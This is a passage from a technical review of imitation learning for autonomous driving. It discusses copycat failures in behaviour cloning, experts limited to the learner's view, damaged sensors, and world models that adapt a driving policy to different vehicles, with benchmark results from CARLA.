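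"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" introduced NoCrash, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Each traffic level has 25 routes, and the car fails a route if it has a significant collision or runs out of time. To improve the driving policy, the researchers added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image alone. This encourages the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road or a green light. In dense traffic, the success rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent in the training town, and from 13 to 24 per cent in a new town with new weather.

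Some cars still got stuck, which Codevilla and colleagues counted as an inertia failure if the car was stationary with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew with the amount of training data, probably because more hours of ordinary driving also include more waiting.

Wen and colleagues looked for direct evidence of copying in six simulated robots, whose policies received joint positions but no speeds. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's mean squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the imitator's, so the imitator repeated itself far more than the expert.

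As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained the policy alongside a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns features that make this prediction difficult. The second network also receives the current action, so the training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. On a two-legged walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. They wrote that the improvement was not yet significant with camera images.

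*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) turned to driving and gave a rough condition for when training favors a copycat. Suppose a copycat has an error of 1 in each frame where the expert changes its action and no error elsewhere, so its average error is the fraction of frames with a change. Training favors the copycat if this fraction is smaller than the average error of the policy that would drive best. Smooth driving lowers the fraction, and complicated images raise the best policy's error, so driving from cameras is especially prone to copying.

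The paper addresses this by giving more weight to the frames where a change occurs. With a weight of 10 on the frame where the traffic light turns green, the copycat's total loss in the example above is 10, while the loss of the policy that reads the light is still about 3. To find such frames automatically, a small network predicts each expert action from earlier actions only, and the frames where its error is largest get more weight in training.

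The tests used NoCrash in dense traffic, with six past frames. The success rates, in per cent, depended heavily on whether the network also received the car's own speed:

| Training method | With the car's speed | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Past frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Past frames, DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Past frames, more weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |

Adding past frames lowered performance by about 10 points when the network already received the car's speed, and raised it by about 16 when it did not. In this benchmark, the car's own speed seems to be most of the useful information that past frames can add. Reweighting stopped the past frames from lowering performance, but a network given a single frame and the speed did just as well.

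DAgger helped less than the theory of Swamy and colleagues might suggest, even with 120,000 extra labels. Their guarantee assumes that the remaining error in the actions is small, which is hard to achieve from images in dense traffic.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses separate networks for memory and control. The first receives the past frames and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action since the previous frame, a task for which knowing the previous action is of little use. The second drives using the first network's features and the current image. Without the car's speed as an input, the system completed 52 of 100 routes in dense traffic, compared with 34 for ordinary training on past frames and 42 for the reweighting method.

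The paper also tested for copying by replacing every past frame with the current one while the car was moving, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. In each case, the policy had just chosen to keep driving on the road shown. After the replacement, the policy trained in the ordinary way on past frames stopped in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent with reweighting and 16 per cent with the separate memory network, so even the best method did not completely remove the copying.

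### What newer policies do with the past

The problem persists despite these remedies. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), robot policies with a history of 24 past steps fitted the recordings better than policies without one, yet could perform worse. Besides copying, the paper mentions a simpler explanation: a longer input is more likely to contain something unfamiliar to the policy. *MOON* (2026), which studies robots that follow written directions, provides some evidence for this. Most of the harm from the history remained when the researchers replaced it with copies of the current frame, or even with noise, which contains no information about past actions. Their method does not change the policy and clears its history only after an alarm.

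Recent driving networks tend to select what they remember. *MomADv2* (2026) filters its memory for continuity over time. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with one difficult situation each, it raised the driving score of its predecessor from 47.9 to 52.3 and the success rate from 18 to 24 per cent. The new version also changed another part of the network, so the filtered memory may not explain the whole improvement. An open-loop test on recordings from the nuScenes dataset varied only the memory. Filtering modestly lowered the average collision rate of the planned paths, from 0.92 to 0.83 per cent.

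*BeyondSight* (2026) comes closer to the belief state of decision theory. It keeps a hypothesis about each road user who disappears from view and updates it as new images arrive. If the cyclist behind the van takes a long time to reappear, the hypothesis can drift or persist after the cyclist has left. The training labels assume fairly smooth motion, so they may not cover a cyclist who stops or turns while hidden.

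A test of memory should distinguish between a pedestrian who has gone out of view and one who was never visible. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) sets up both cases in CARLA, at a crossing hidden by a stationary vehicle. In the first, the dashboard camera briefly shows the pedestrian before the vehicle blocks the view. In the second, the pedestrian stays hidden until stepping out. Memory can help only in the first case, so a policy that improves equally in both has probably just learned to approach the crossing more slowly.

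Causal confusion can also come from too much detail about the current scene. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) studied a network that turns six camera images into an overhead grid of 100 by 100 cells. When planning, the network often focused on distant cells that were irrelevant or hidden from view. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training routes.

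Cutting off the sides of the grid and merging the remaining cells into a coarser grid of 25 by 15 raised the driving score on Bench2Drive from 66.9 to 82.6 and the success rate from 36 to 57 per cent. The open-loop error hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so a test on recordings would not have shown the improvement. Merging the cells further, into a grid of 20 by 12, brought the driving score back down to 66.4. The useful amount of detail therefore has to be found through closed-loop experiments.

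### An expert with the learner's view

Warrington and colleagues' A2D narrows the imitation gap by training the expert as well as the student, but many experts in CARLA are hand-written programs. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote one of these programs by hand.

The original expert, PDM-Lite, has access to the exact position and movement of every vehicle and pedestrian. The new version ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car, and takes account of road users' size, the weather and the time of day. It reacts only to traffic lights visible to the camera. The learner isn't given speed limits, and speed limit signs are only occasionally visible to it, so the new expert drives no faster than the limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

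Nguyen and colleagues also made the expert allow for uncertainty in what it does see. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and it brakes for visible hazards nearby even when their exact speeds predict no collision. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are, which leaves some room for a learner that slightly misjudges their distance or speed.

The same camera-and-lidar network was trained three times on each expert's data, with equally large datasets. Switching to the new expert's data raised the average driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. Under the scoring rule used here, one fewer vehicle collision per route would raise the score by slightly more than that. On the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two experts drove about equally well, scoring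 73 each on Longest6 v2, so the improvement did not come from the new expert being a better driver.

The comparison changed visibility and certainty together, so it does not show how much of the difference came from hiding road users and how much from wider safety margins. It is still good evidence that an expert's extra information harms a learner in practice. Song and colleagues had found something similar with walking robots, where some experts trained with more noise produced better learners.

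The learner also received only the next target point on the route, often some distance away, whereas the expert followed a detailed path. If that point lay in the neighbouring lane, the learner steered straight for it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues first moved the target point to an earlier stage of the learner's network, where it could interact with the sensor data, and then added the previous and following target points.

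| Changes, each added to the last | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert with less information | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point used earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

These networks had lidar, and a blind spot for the cameras matters less if another sensor covers it. In a later comparison with more training data, Nguyen and colleagues trained versions with different sensors. Adding lidar or radar to the cameras raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 43 to 52, though the difference on Bench2Drive was only about 3 points. Replacing all-round camera coverage with a 140-degree front view did no measurable harm when the network had both lidar and radar (57 compared with 54, with standard deviations of 3 and 5).

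The best version scored 62, 11 points below the experts. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the errors that accumulate in behaviour cloning. Letting the expert correct the learner's own driving would address this. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does so for pedestrians who step out from hiding. Every half second, the simulator renders new camera images, the policy plans, and the car moves to the first planned waypoint. A rule-based expert then supplies a better plan for each situation the policy reaches. But if that plan depends on knowing where the hidden pedestrian is, the correction will bring back the problem LEAD set out to remove.

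### Recurrent networks, world models and critics

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next instead of using a fixed window of past frames, so in principle it can remember the cyclist for as long as necessary. But training it by imitation rewards copying in the same way. On the two-legged walker, Wen and colleagues' recurrent imitator averaged a reward of 190, compared with 592 for an ordinary network with stacked observations. On another robot, the two were about equal, at 830 and 820.

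World models offer a different way to learn from sequences. They predict how the scene will develop after each action, so the policy can be trained inside them. The lane-keeping trials of Goff and colleagues show how much this can help, but they don't isolate the value of memory, because the learned simulator also exposed the policy to the results of its own mistakes. A world model also can't determine who is hidden behind a particular van.

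Think2Drive learned to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning in a world model, using privileged information about the scene rather than camera images. Its success shows that this method can learn difficult manoeuvres when nothing important is hidden. Holtz and colleagues list Think2Drive as one of the two experts usually used to generate training data.

An asymmetric critic uses privileged information to judge the policy's actions, but only during training. A simulator can supply this information with almost no extra computation. The policy still needs a new camera image after every action, though, and reinforcement learning requires a great many actions. According to *LaWanle* (2026), reinforcement learning for driving therefore either gives the policy privileged state as input or trains it on camera images in reconstructed scenes, which takes a large number of simulated drives.

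*OPTED* (2026) tries to avoid this rendering load by using a teacher that needs no rendered images. The camera policy drives and the teacher labels the states it reaches, which takes far fewer rendered images than reinforcement learning. However, a critic can reward the camera policy for slowing down near a van even if nobody is there, whereas a teacher whose input shows that the road is clear may label driving on as the correct action.

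Another limitation of scenes reconstructed from a car's own recordings is that they contain only the road users that car detected, so a pedestrian who stayed behind a van the whole time is missing. *DriveE2E* (2025) builds 800 traffic scenarios at 15 intersections from roadside sensors, which can record people that a passing car would miss. However, the recorded traffic does not react to the test car, so a driver who would have braked for it in reality may hit it in the simulation.

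### When the scene looks different

Darkness, like glare, makes some objects hard to recognise and hides others completely. Training on more night-time data can teach a policy to recognise dim lane markings, but not to detect a pedestrian whom the headlights do not reach.

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) mostly tested changes in appearance. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from real recordings, and varied five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained the policies in one combination of these factors, usually a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, and tested them in others. A drive counted as a success if it lasted 200 steps, just under seven seconds, without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

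Averaged over the unfamiliar conditions, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 37 per cent of drives and a convolutional network in 40 per cent. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, reached 57 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf then gave the transformer features from large networks already trained on huge collections of ordinary images, which raised its success rate to between 84 and 89 per cent, depending on the network. The best of these networks, BLIP-2, took 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 13 m/s travels about 31 metres. DINO reached 84 per cent and took roughly 40 milliseconds per image.

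Among single changes, those from rural to urban surroundings and from day to night lowered success most consistently, by about 31 per cent each. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 per cent, and moderate rain by 7 per cent. Changing from night to day lowered success by 67 per cent, more than twice as much as the reverse.

Combined changes did not simply add up. Moving to a city at night cost 29 per cent, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting brings out the edges of the road. A change from spring to summer together with a change from day to night cost 81 per cent. The number of changes mattered less for the networks with pretrained features:

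| Success rate (%) | No change | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Transformer, one frame | 100 | 63 | 56 | 49 |
| Transformer, 16 frames | 61 | 61 | 46 | 37 |
| Transformer with DINO features, one frame | – | 86 | 82 | 85 |

Mallak and Maalouf describe the policies with 16 frames as more resilient to a first change, since their success rate barely fell. But the transformer with 16 frames had a success rate of only 61 per cent in its training conditions, where the single-frame version never failed. Its average success rate over the unfamiliar conditions was also 8 points lower. Copying or the larger input could explain this. Sixteen frames at 30 per second cover only about half a second, which is enough to estimate speeds but not to retain information about a cyclist for long.

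More varied data helped, as expected for changes in appearance. When the BLIP-2 policy trained on rural nights as well as rural days, its success in a city by day rose from 61 to 70 per cent, but fell from 100 to 98 per cent in the original conditions. The effect of the amount of data is less clear. The study reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training set from 5 to 14 recorded drives, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. Between two transformers that both trained on summer data, the gain was 4.8 points.

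### Missing and damaged images

An open-loop test can make the loss of a camera look almost harmless. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) ran such a test on nuScenes recordings, using a network that draws on its earlier predictions and plans to make new ones. The network's planned paths led to a collision in 0.09 per cent of cases with all cameras, 0.22 per cent with only the front camera and 1.83 per cent with blank images. However, *LaWanle* points out that a network can achieve a low position error on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's own motion.

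*Driving on Memory* (2026) replaced the live camera input with stored memories of earlier drives through the same places, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic. Given some information about the car's initial motion, the network still came close to the best camera-based systems on both versions of the NAVSIM benchmark. The substitution worked much less well on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, which run in closed loop with more demanding situations. A small drop in NAVSIM score after a camera failure is therefore weak evidence that a policy can cope with such failures.

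*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests on the 36 routes of CARLA's Longest6 benchmark with degraded input from the front camera, the lidar or both. The eight kinds of camera degradation included a blackout, dirt on the lens, glare, motion blur and low light. Each affected sensor had one kind of degradation for the whole route.

Their network learns which parts of its input to distrust. During training, a program damages the images and lidar scans and records how badly it has damaged each spot. The network learns to predict a high uncertainty V there. It then multiplies the features from each spot by

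t · exp(−ηV),

where η is a learned positive number and t is the share of trust given to that sensor as a whole. When ηV is 2, only 14 per cent of the signal remains, before the factor t. Dirt on one part of the lens thus need not make the rest of the image useless.

| Driving score | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
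| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Both sensors, TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Both sensors, weighted by uncertainty | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A second sensor helped only if the network combined the two well. When the camera was damaged, a network that gave camera and lidar equal weight did no better than one without lidar, even though the lidar was intact. TransFuser, an established design that learns how to combine the two sensors, did much better, and the uncertainty weighting added another 8.5 to 13.7 points. The standard deviations were around 6 points over three runs, so the margins are uncertain, but the three designs ranked in the same order in all three tests. These scores all come from tests with damage, so they do not measure how much the damage lowered performance.

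Low light and blur, which affect the whole image, tended to make TransFuser leave the road, while local damage, such as dirt on the lens, more often led to collisions. On one dark route, TransFuser drove onto the gravel beside a bend after mistaking it for road surface.

Tao and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same kinds of damage, though with different routes and random variations. A shift in colour raised the network's predicted uncertainty by only 10 per cent, and it is unclear whether that matters for driving. Real faults may also look different from the simulated ones. For localised dirt or glare, training can make the network rely on other parts of the image or on the lidar, but it cannot recover what the dirt covers.

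When the whole image is lost, the network has no intact region to rely on. A camera blackout raised the predicted uncertainty to about 37 times its normal level but lowered the camera's share of trust by only 0.11, whereas a lidar blackout lowered the lidar's share by 0.47. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal for each sensor's health, or a fallback policy for complete failures. Their network also estimates the overall uncertainty of its planned waypoints, which a safety controller could use to determine when to take over.

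## Simulator experiments in which the policy is moved to a different vehicle

A policy with undamaged sensors can still lose most of its driving score when it is moved to another vehicle. Oh and Park measured this loss in CARLA with TransFuser++, which, like its predecessor TransFuser, combines cameras with lidar. The network was trained in a Lincoln saloon, where it scored 80.27. Without further training, it averaged 19.31 on 27 models from CARLA's vehicle catalogue and 28.77 on another 31 vehicles. On the 27 models, it completed an average of only 47 per cent of the route, often because the vehicle crashed or got stuck.

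### Giving the network the vehicle's specifications

MVAdapt, which Oh and Park built to reduce this loss, gives the network a list of the vehicle's properties, including its dimensions, mass, engine and gears. These values vary widely in size, so a preprocessing step scales them to a common range. A small network, the physics encoder, then compresses them into a single vector.

The part of TransFuser++ that reads the camera images and lidar scans stays frozen during training. It supplies eight scene vectors, one for each future waypoint. MVAdapt combines them with the vehicle vector through cross-attention, in which the vehicle vector provides a query q and each scene vector provides a key k and a value. In standard attention, the weight on a scene vector is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the dimension of q and k, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Since q depends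 on the vehicle, the same junction produces different features for a truck and a small car. A recurrent network turns these features into eight waypoints, and a PID controller follows them.

Oh and Park trained their policy on about a million frames in which CARLA's autopilot drove the 27 vehicle models without an accident. They also adapted two methods for walking robots, URMA and BodyTransformer. Both used the same training data and vehicle properties, but combined those properties with the scene differently.

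| Average driving score | 27 training vehicles | 31 unseen vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, unchanged | 19.31 | 28.77 |
| URMA-style | 33.25 | 24.39 |
| BodyTransformer-style | 36.92 | 23.21 |
| MVAdapt | 78.21 | 63.02 |

MVAdapt nearly matched the original network's score in its own car. On the unseen vehicles it completed 97 per cent of the route on average but committed more infractions. The other two methods did worse on these vehicles than the unchanged network, so a list of specifications does not help unless the network learns to use it in a way that generalizes to new vehicles.

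The unseen vehicles include a large truck and a very small car that Oh and Park left out of the training data, as well as vehicles with physical properties drawn at random from realistic ranges. Many of the randomly generated vehicles may closely resemble a training vehicle, so the average score of 63 is weak evidence of performance in extreme cases. On the large truck, MVAdapt scored 30.37. It finished every route, but its penalty factor was 0.30, equivalent to two to three vehicle collisions per route. After further training on about 37,000 frames from that truck, the score rose to 61.90 and the penalty factor to 0.62, equivalent to about one collision per route.

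Oh and Park ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. On the long routes of one CARLA town, unchanged TransFuser++ scored 25.4. Appending the vehicle's properties to the scene features raised the score to 32.1, and cross-attention without the physics encoder raised it to 28.9. With both the encoder and cross-attention, the score was 82.47. It is odd that two parts that add 3 to 7 points separately add 57 together. This could happen if neither is much use without the other, but Oh and Park don't report the spread over repeated training runs, which would help in judging such a large jump.

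MVAdapt also needs the vehicle's properties in advance. In terms of a hidden-parameter decision process, it is given part of θ rather than having to infer it. This suits a manufacturer who installs one network in several vehicle models, but it does not help with changes that nobody has measured. The listed properties leave out tyre friction, brake strength and steering delay. Oh and Park leave actuator differences and adaptation during the drive to future work. The experiment also kept the visual task the same, whereas a real truck's cameras would sit higher than a saloon's.

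### The network or the controller

Oh and Park used the same PID controller and settings for every vehicle. TransFuser++ may therefore have lost some of the 61 points because the controller tracked good waypoints poorly.

The bicycle model shows how much a fixed setting can matter. Suppose a controller turns the front wheels by half a degree for every degree that the vehicle's heading is off. For small angles, the heading error e then changes at the rate

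−v · 0.5e / L,

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. At 8 m/s, a saloon with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres reduces the error to 37 per cent of its initial value in 0.7 seconds. A bus with a wheelbase of 5.6 metres takes 1.4 seconds, during which it travels 11 metres, so it runs wide in bends. A microcar with a wheelbase of 1.5 metres needs less than 0.4 seconds, but it has the opposite problem. If the steering responds 0.2 seconds late, the microcar's heading overshoots, while the saloon's and the bus's do not.

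Two of the failures that Oh and Park describe seem to have different causes. In a Mini Cooper, the BodyTransformer-style network planned a right turn with a curvature suited to a mid-size car, but the Mini turned more sharply and got stuck on the kerb. Better tracking of the planned curve might have prevented this. In a Tesla Cybertruck, the URMA-style network misjudged a right turn and ended up blocked by another car. Avoiding this required a different plan, and MVAdapt planned a path with enough room for the wide vehicle.

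MVAdapt's results show that the fixed controller can drive most of the 27 models reasonably well when it receives suitable waypoints. The controller may still have hurt driving with the original waypoints, because the new ones may partly make up for its poor settings. Rerunning the unchanged TransFuser++ with the controller retuned for each vehicle would help settle this, but Oh and Park report no such test.

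The two sources of error can also reinforce each other. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) found that networks of this type steer towards the next target point on the route once they have accumulated enough steering error. This brings the car back to the middle of the lane if the point is nearby, but if the point lies beyond a bend, heading straight for it can take the car out of the lane. A badly tuned controller may therefore cause a tracking error that gives the network an unfamiliar view, which then leads to a bad plan.

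*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Pipelines for Autonomous Driving* (Ajak, Ong and Malik, 2024) tested TransFuser, which outputs waypoints, and CIL++, which outputs steering and pedal commands directly, in several unfamiliar CARLA vehicles without retraining the networks or retuning the controller. TransFuser adapted better, although its performance suffered when the class of car changed significantly. This supports the expectation of PilotNet's engineers that a trajectory carries over to other vehicles more easily than a steering command. However, TransFuser uses lidar as well as cameras, and the two networks differ in many other ways, so the form of the output may not explain the whole difference. CIL++ is also the only camera-only policy in these experiments on changing the vehicle.

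A controller made for the vehicle does not guarantee good tracking either. *Vehicle Type Specific Waypoint Generation* (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a separate waypoint follower for each of four CARLA vehicles: a fire truck, a small delivery truck, a Tesla Model 3 and a Jeep. The waypoints came from a person driving each vehicle through four scenarios, so the vehicle could physically reach them, but the fire truck's follower still solved only three of its four. The method then adapts plans to each vehicle without retraining the general planner. The planner proposes several trajectories, and the method is more likely to choose those for which the follower's estimate of its own future success is higher.

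Even when the policy stays in one vehicle, some of the performance loss arises between the planner and the controller. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) improves closed-loop driving by adjusting the trajectory before the controller receives it, without changing the policy's training.

The clearest attempt to separate control from planning comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*. They started with DreamerV3, a general-purpose method that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. Their policy outputs steering and pedal commands and receives a simulated overhead map instead of camera images. For a changed vehicle, they kept the policy and corrected only its commands. If f is a model of the original vehicle and f′ a model of the new one, the corrected command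 a′ is the one for which

f′(s, a′) = f(s, a).

The new vehicle therefore moves exactly as the old one would have. If a car is 50 per cent heavier, for example, half throttle becomes three-quarters throttle.

Li and colleagues varied the mass and maximum steering angle of a simulated car between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values and ran 100 drives for each of 25 combinations. The uncorrected policy did much worse in most of the changed cars. Correcting the commands recovered part of the lost performance, more when the mass changed than when the steering limit did.

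A car's steering limit determines how tightly it can turn. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the smallest turning radius is 3.3 metres if the front wheels turn by up to 40 degrees, and 7.7 metres if they turn by up to 20 degrees. No steering command satisfies the equation above for a tighter turn, so the car needs a different path. A perfect controller can therefore remove only the performance loss from manoeuvres the new vehicle can still perform. Removing the rest requires changing the policy. The experiment does not show how large each part of the loss was for TransFuser++, which already had a feedback controller.

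### Separating the vehicle's motion from the scene

An ordinary world model learns from images how the scene changes after each steering or pedal command, so its predictions depend on how the training car responds to those commands. When the car changes, all of these predictions can become wrong, even though the road and the other drivers behave as before.

Li and colleagues' own system, Vehicle Dynamics embedded Dreamer (VDD), splits the prediction in two. Let c be the car's own motion, e the rest of the scene and a the command. VDD assumes that

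p(e′, c′ | e, c, a) = p(e′ | e, c) · p(c′ | c, a).

The first factor of the world model is a neural network that predicts the scene from the car's acceleration and rate of turn. The second is a bicycle model with adjustable parameters, which alone receives the command. A heavier car needs more throttle to reach the same acceleration, but the same acceleration still changes the scene in the same way. Replacing the bicycle model's parameters is therefore enough to update the world model for a different car.

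The assumption holds better for changes in mass or steering than for changes in size. A longer vehicle with the same acceleration and turn rate sweeps through a different area of the junction and may hit something the shorter one misses. Li and colleagues did not vary the car's dimensions.

VDD's policy outputs a goal state, and a PID controller computes the steering and pedal commands. Training penalizes the policy for goals that the controller cannot reach in the time allowed. Performance fell considerably without this penalty, while removing the controller from the model made only a small difference.

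In the original car, VDD succeeded in 70 per cent of drives through a busy roundabout, compared with 53 per cent for DreamerV3. At a junction, it succeeded in 88 per cent, slightly below DreamerV3's 91 per cent. In the changed cars, VDD's performance stayed stable as the mass varied and improved with a larger steering limit. It fell with a smaller steering limit because the car could not reach some of VDD's goals.

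A further variant deals with this by training the policy on imagined drives in cars with other parameters. The policy also receives the ratio of each parameter to its original value, so it can learn to plan a wider turn when the steering limit is halved. With the limit halved, the variant earned considerably more reward than plain VDD. Like MVAdapt, it needs the vehicle's parameters, but Li and colleagues also tested it with initially incorrect values. They froze the policy and updated the parameter estimates from the recorded motion after every ten drives. Over several rounds, the estimates approached the true values and the reward tended to rise.

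All of these tests with changed cars used exact measurements of the car's own motion and a two-layer overhead map showing the road and surrounding vehicles. Li and colleagues also trained VDD with a front camera and a route map for an unprotected left turn in CARLA, where it succeeded in 94 per cent of drives, compared with 91 per cent for DreamerV3. These camera tests used only the original car, so they don't show how a camera-based policy handles a different vehicle. On recorded traffic from Pittsburgh, again with overhead maps, VDD succeeded in 77 per cent of drives, DreamerV3 in 79 per cent, and a simple rule-based driver in 93 per cent.

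### Estimating the vehicle during the drive

*Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DynaDreamer, a system that continuously estimates the vehicle's parameters from its recent motion. Its input is also a simulated overhead map, which shows the road, the planned route, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. The vehicle stays at the centre of the map, and everything else rotates when it turns.

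How much a vehicle turns at a given speed and steering angle depends on its wheelbase. By the bicycle model, a microcar with a wheelbase of 1.52 metres, travelling at 8 m/s with its front wheels at 5 degrees, turns by 0.046 radians in a tenth of a second. This moves an object 20 metres away by 0.92 metres across the map. In a bus with a wheelbase of 5.63 metres, the same speed and steering angle move the object only 0.25 metres. A world model without information about the vehicle has to allow for both movements.

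Wang and colleagues express this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let o be the current map, o′ the next one, a the command and g the vehicle's own movement between the two maps. Then

H(o′ | o, a) = I(g; o′ | o, a) + H(o′ | o, a, g).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next map. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the vehicle's own movement is known, for example because another driver may brake. The mutual information I is the uncertainty that comes only from not knowing g. If four equally likely vehicles would produce four clearly different maps, I is 2 bits. Knowing g removes those 2 bits and leaves the uncertainty about traffic unchanged.

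This matters most when the policy trains inside the world model. The model receives no new maps during an imagined drive, so it cannot correct wrong predictions of the vehicle's movement, and the errors add up. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the vehicle's dynamics lowers the smallest possible mismatch between the model's prediction and what it infers after seeing the next map. The proof assumes that the recorded driving is varied enough to distinguish the vehicles and that the estimator's training error approaches zero.

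The equation holds for any world model, but it includes only the current map and command. A model with memory can also infer how the vehicle responds from earlier maps and commands. DynaDreamer derives its vehicle information from the recent past too, so an ordinary world model with a good memory may already have access to much of it. DynaDreamer's practical advantage may be that direct measurements of speed and rotation, together with a physical model, make the vehicle's response much easier to learn.

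The estimator receives a short window of commands and measurements: forward and sideways speed, forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate of turn and its change. From these it estimates seven parameters: the mass, the resistance to turning (yaw inertia), the distances from the centre of mass to the two axles, the stiffness of the front and rear tyres, and the maximum steering angle. It calculates approximate forces from standard parameter values to make a first estimate, then repeats the calculation with that estimate.

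A bicycle model with tyre forces uses the estimated parameters to predict the vehicle's motion, and small neural networks correct for what the model leaves out. The estimator learns from the true parameters, which the simulator provides during training, and from its errors in predicting the next five steps. The estimator's internal summary of the vehicle rescales and shifts the values in every layer of the world model. The estimator keeps updating this summary during imagined drives, using predicted motion in place of measurements.

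Wang and colleagues trained each system on 17 CARLA vehicles, from saloons to trucks, and randomly varied their mass, tyres and steering, a form of domain randomization. They tested each system on these vehicles and two new ones. The Fusorosa bus has a longer wheelbase than any training vehicle, and the Microlino, a 706-kilogram microcar, is shorter and lighter than any of them. Each result below comes from 100 drives. DynaDreamer builds on the world model STORM, and the three ablations are versions with a part removed.

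| Success rate (%) | Town, training vehicles | Town, bus | Town, microcar | Highway, training vehicles | Highway, bus | Highway, microcar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 55 | 71 | 66 | 56 | 55 | 57 |
| STORM, vehicle information to the policy only | 32 | 54 | 38 | 78 | 87 | 87 |
| DynaDreamer without the physical model | 60 | 92 | 61 | 92 | 97 | 86 |
| DynaDreamer without rescaling in every layer | 57 | 82 | 65 | 91 | 97 | 95 |
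| DynaDreamer trained on one-step predictions | 62 | 77 | 84 | 91 | 91 | 84 |
| DynaDreamer | 69 | 90 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 82 |

In town, DynaDreamer succeeded in 82.0 per cent of drives on average over the three groups, compared with 64.0 per cent for STORM. When only the policy received the vehicle information, the average was 41.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower average to training the policy in a world model that lacks the vehicle information, so the imagined vehicle may not respond as the actual one will.

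The highway results do not fit this explanation well. Giving the vehicle information only to the policy raised the highway average from 56 to 84 per cent, although the world model did not receive this information on the highway or in town. Giving the information to the world model worked better in both places, but only the town results support the idea that giving it to the policy alone does harm.

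Simpler versions also beat the full system on the highway. The version without the physical model averaged 92 per cent and the version without rescaling 94 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for DynaDreamer. With 100 drives, a success rate near 90 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The microcar result is less likely to be chance, because DynaDreamer succeeded in 82 per cent of those drives, fewer than any other version with vehicle information and 13 points below the version without rescaling.

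Wang and colleagues attribute the success of the simpler versions to the highway's gentle bends, which hardly excite the vehicle's sideways dynamics. Knowing those dynamics is then less useful, and there is less data for estimating them. The estimates may therefore be poor, and in an unfamiliar vehicle a poor estimate could do more harm than a rough general rule.

The best evidence for the physical model comes from the microcar's drives in town. The full system succeeded in 87 per cent of them and collided in 10 per cent, compared with 61 and 35 per cent without the model. On the bus, the two versions performed about equally well. The case for estimating physical parameters, rather than learning any useful summary of the vehicle's recent motion, therefore depends largely on one vehicle in one town.

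DynaDreamer succeeded in 90 per cent of town drives with the unfamiliar bus, compared with 69 per cent with its training vehicles. All of its failures with the training vehicles were collisions, whereas no system in the comparison collided with anything when driving the bus, in town or on the highway. This was true even of a DreamerV3 policy that reached its destination in only 22 per cent of its town drives. Something about the bus drives evidently made collisions unlikely whatever the policy did, perhaps a lower speed or fewer conflicts with other traffic. The higher success rate is therefore not evidence that DynaDreamer handles a bus better than a saloon. The comparison with STORM, which succeeded in 71 per cent of town drives with the same bus, is more informative.

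### Good predictions from wrong parameters

DynaDreamer's parameter estimates were often far off. On the training vehicles, the average error was 33 per cent for mass, 51 per cent for yaw inertia and 9 per cent for maximum steering angle. On the two new vehicles, the average error over all seven parameters was 148 per cent. Yet DynaDreamer predicted the new vehicles' motion most accurately in the comparison, and its prediction error rose only from 0.250 one step ahead to 0.277 five steps ahead. For the version trained on one-step predictions, the error rose from 0.711 to 2.894.

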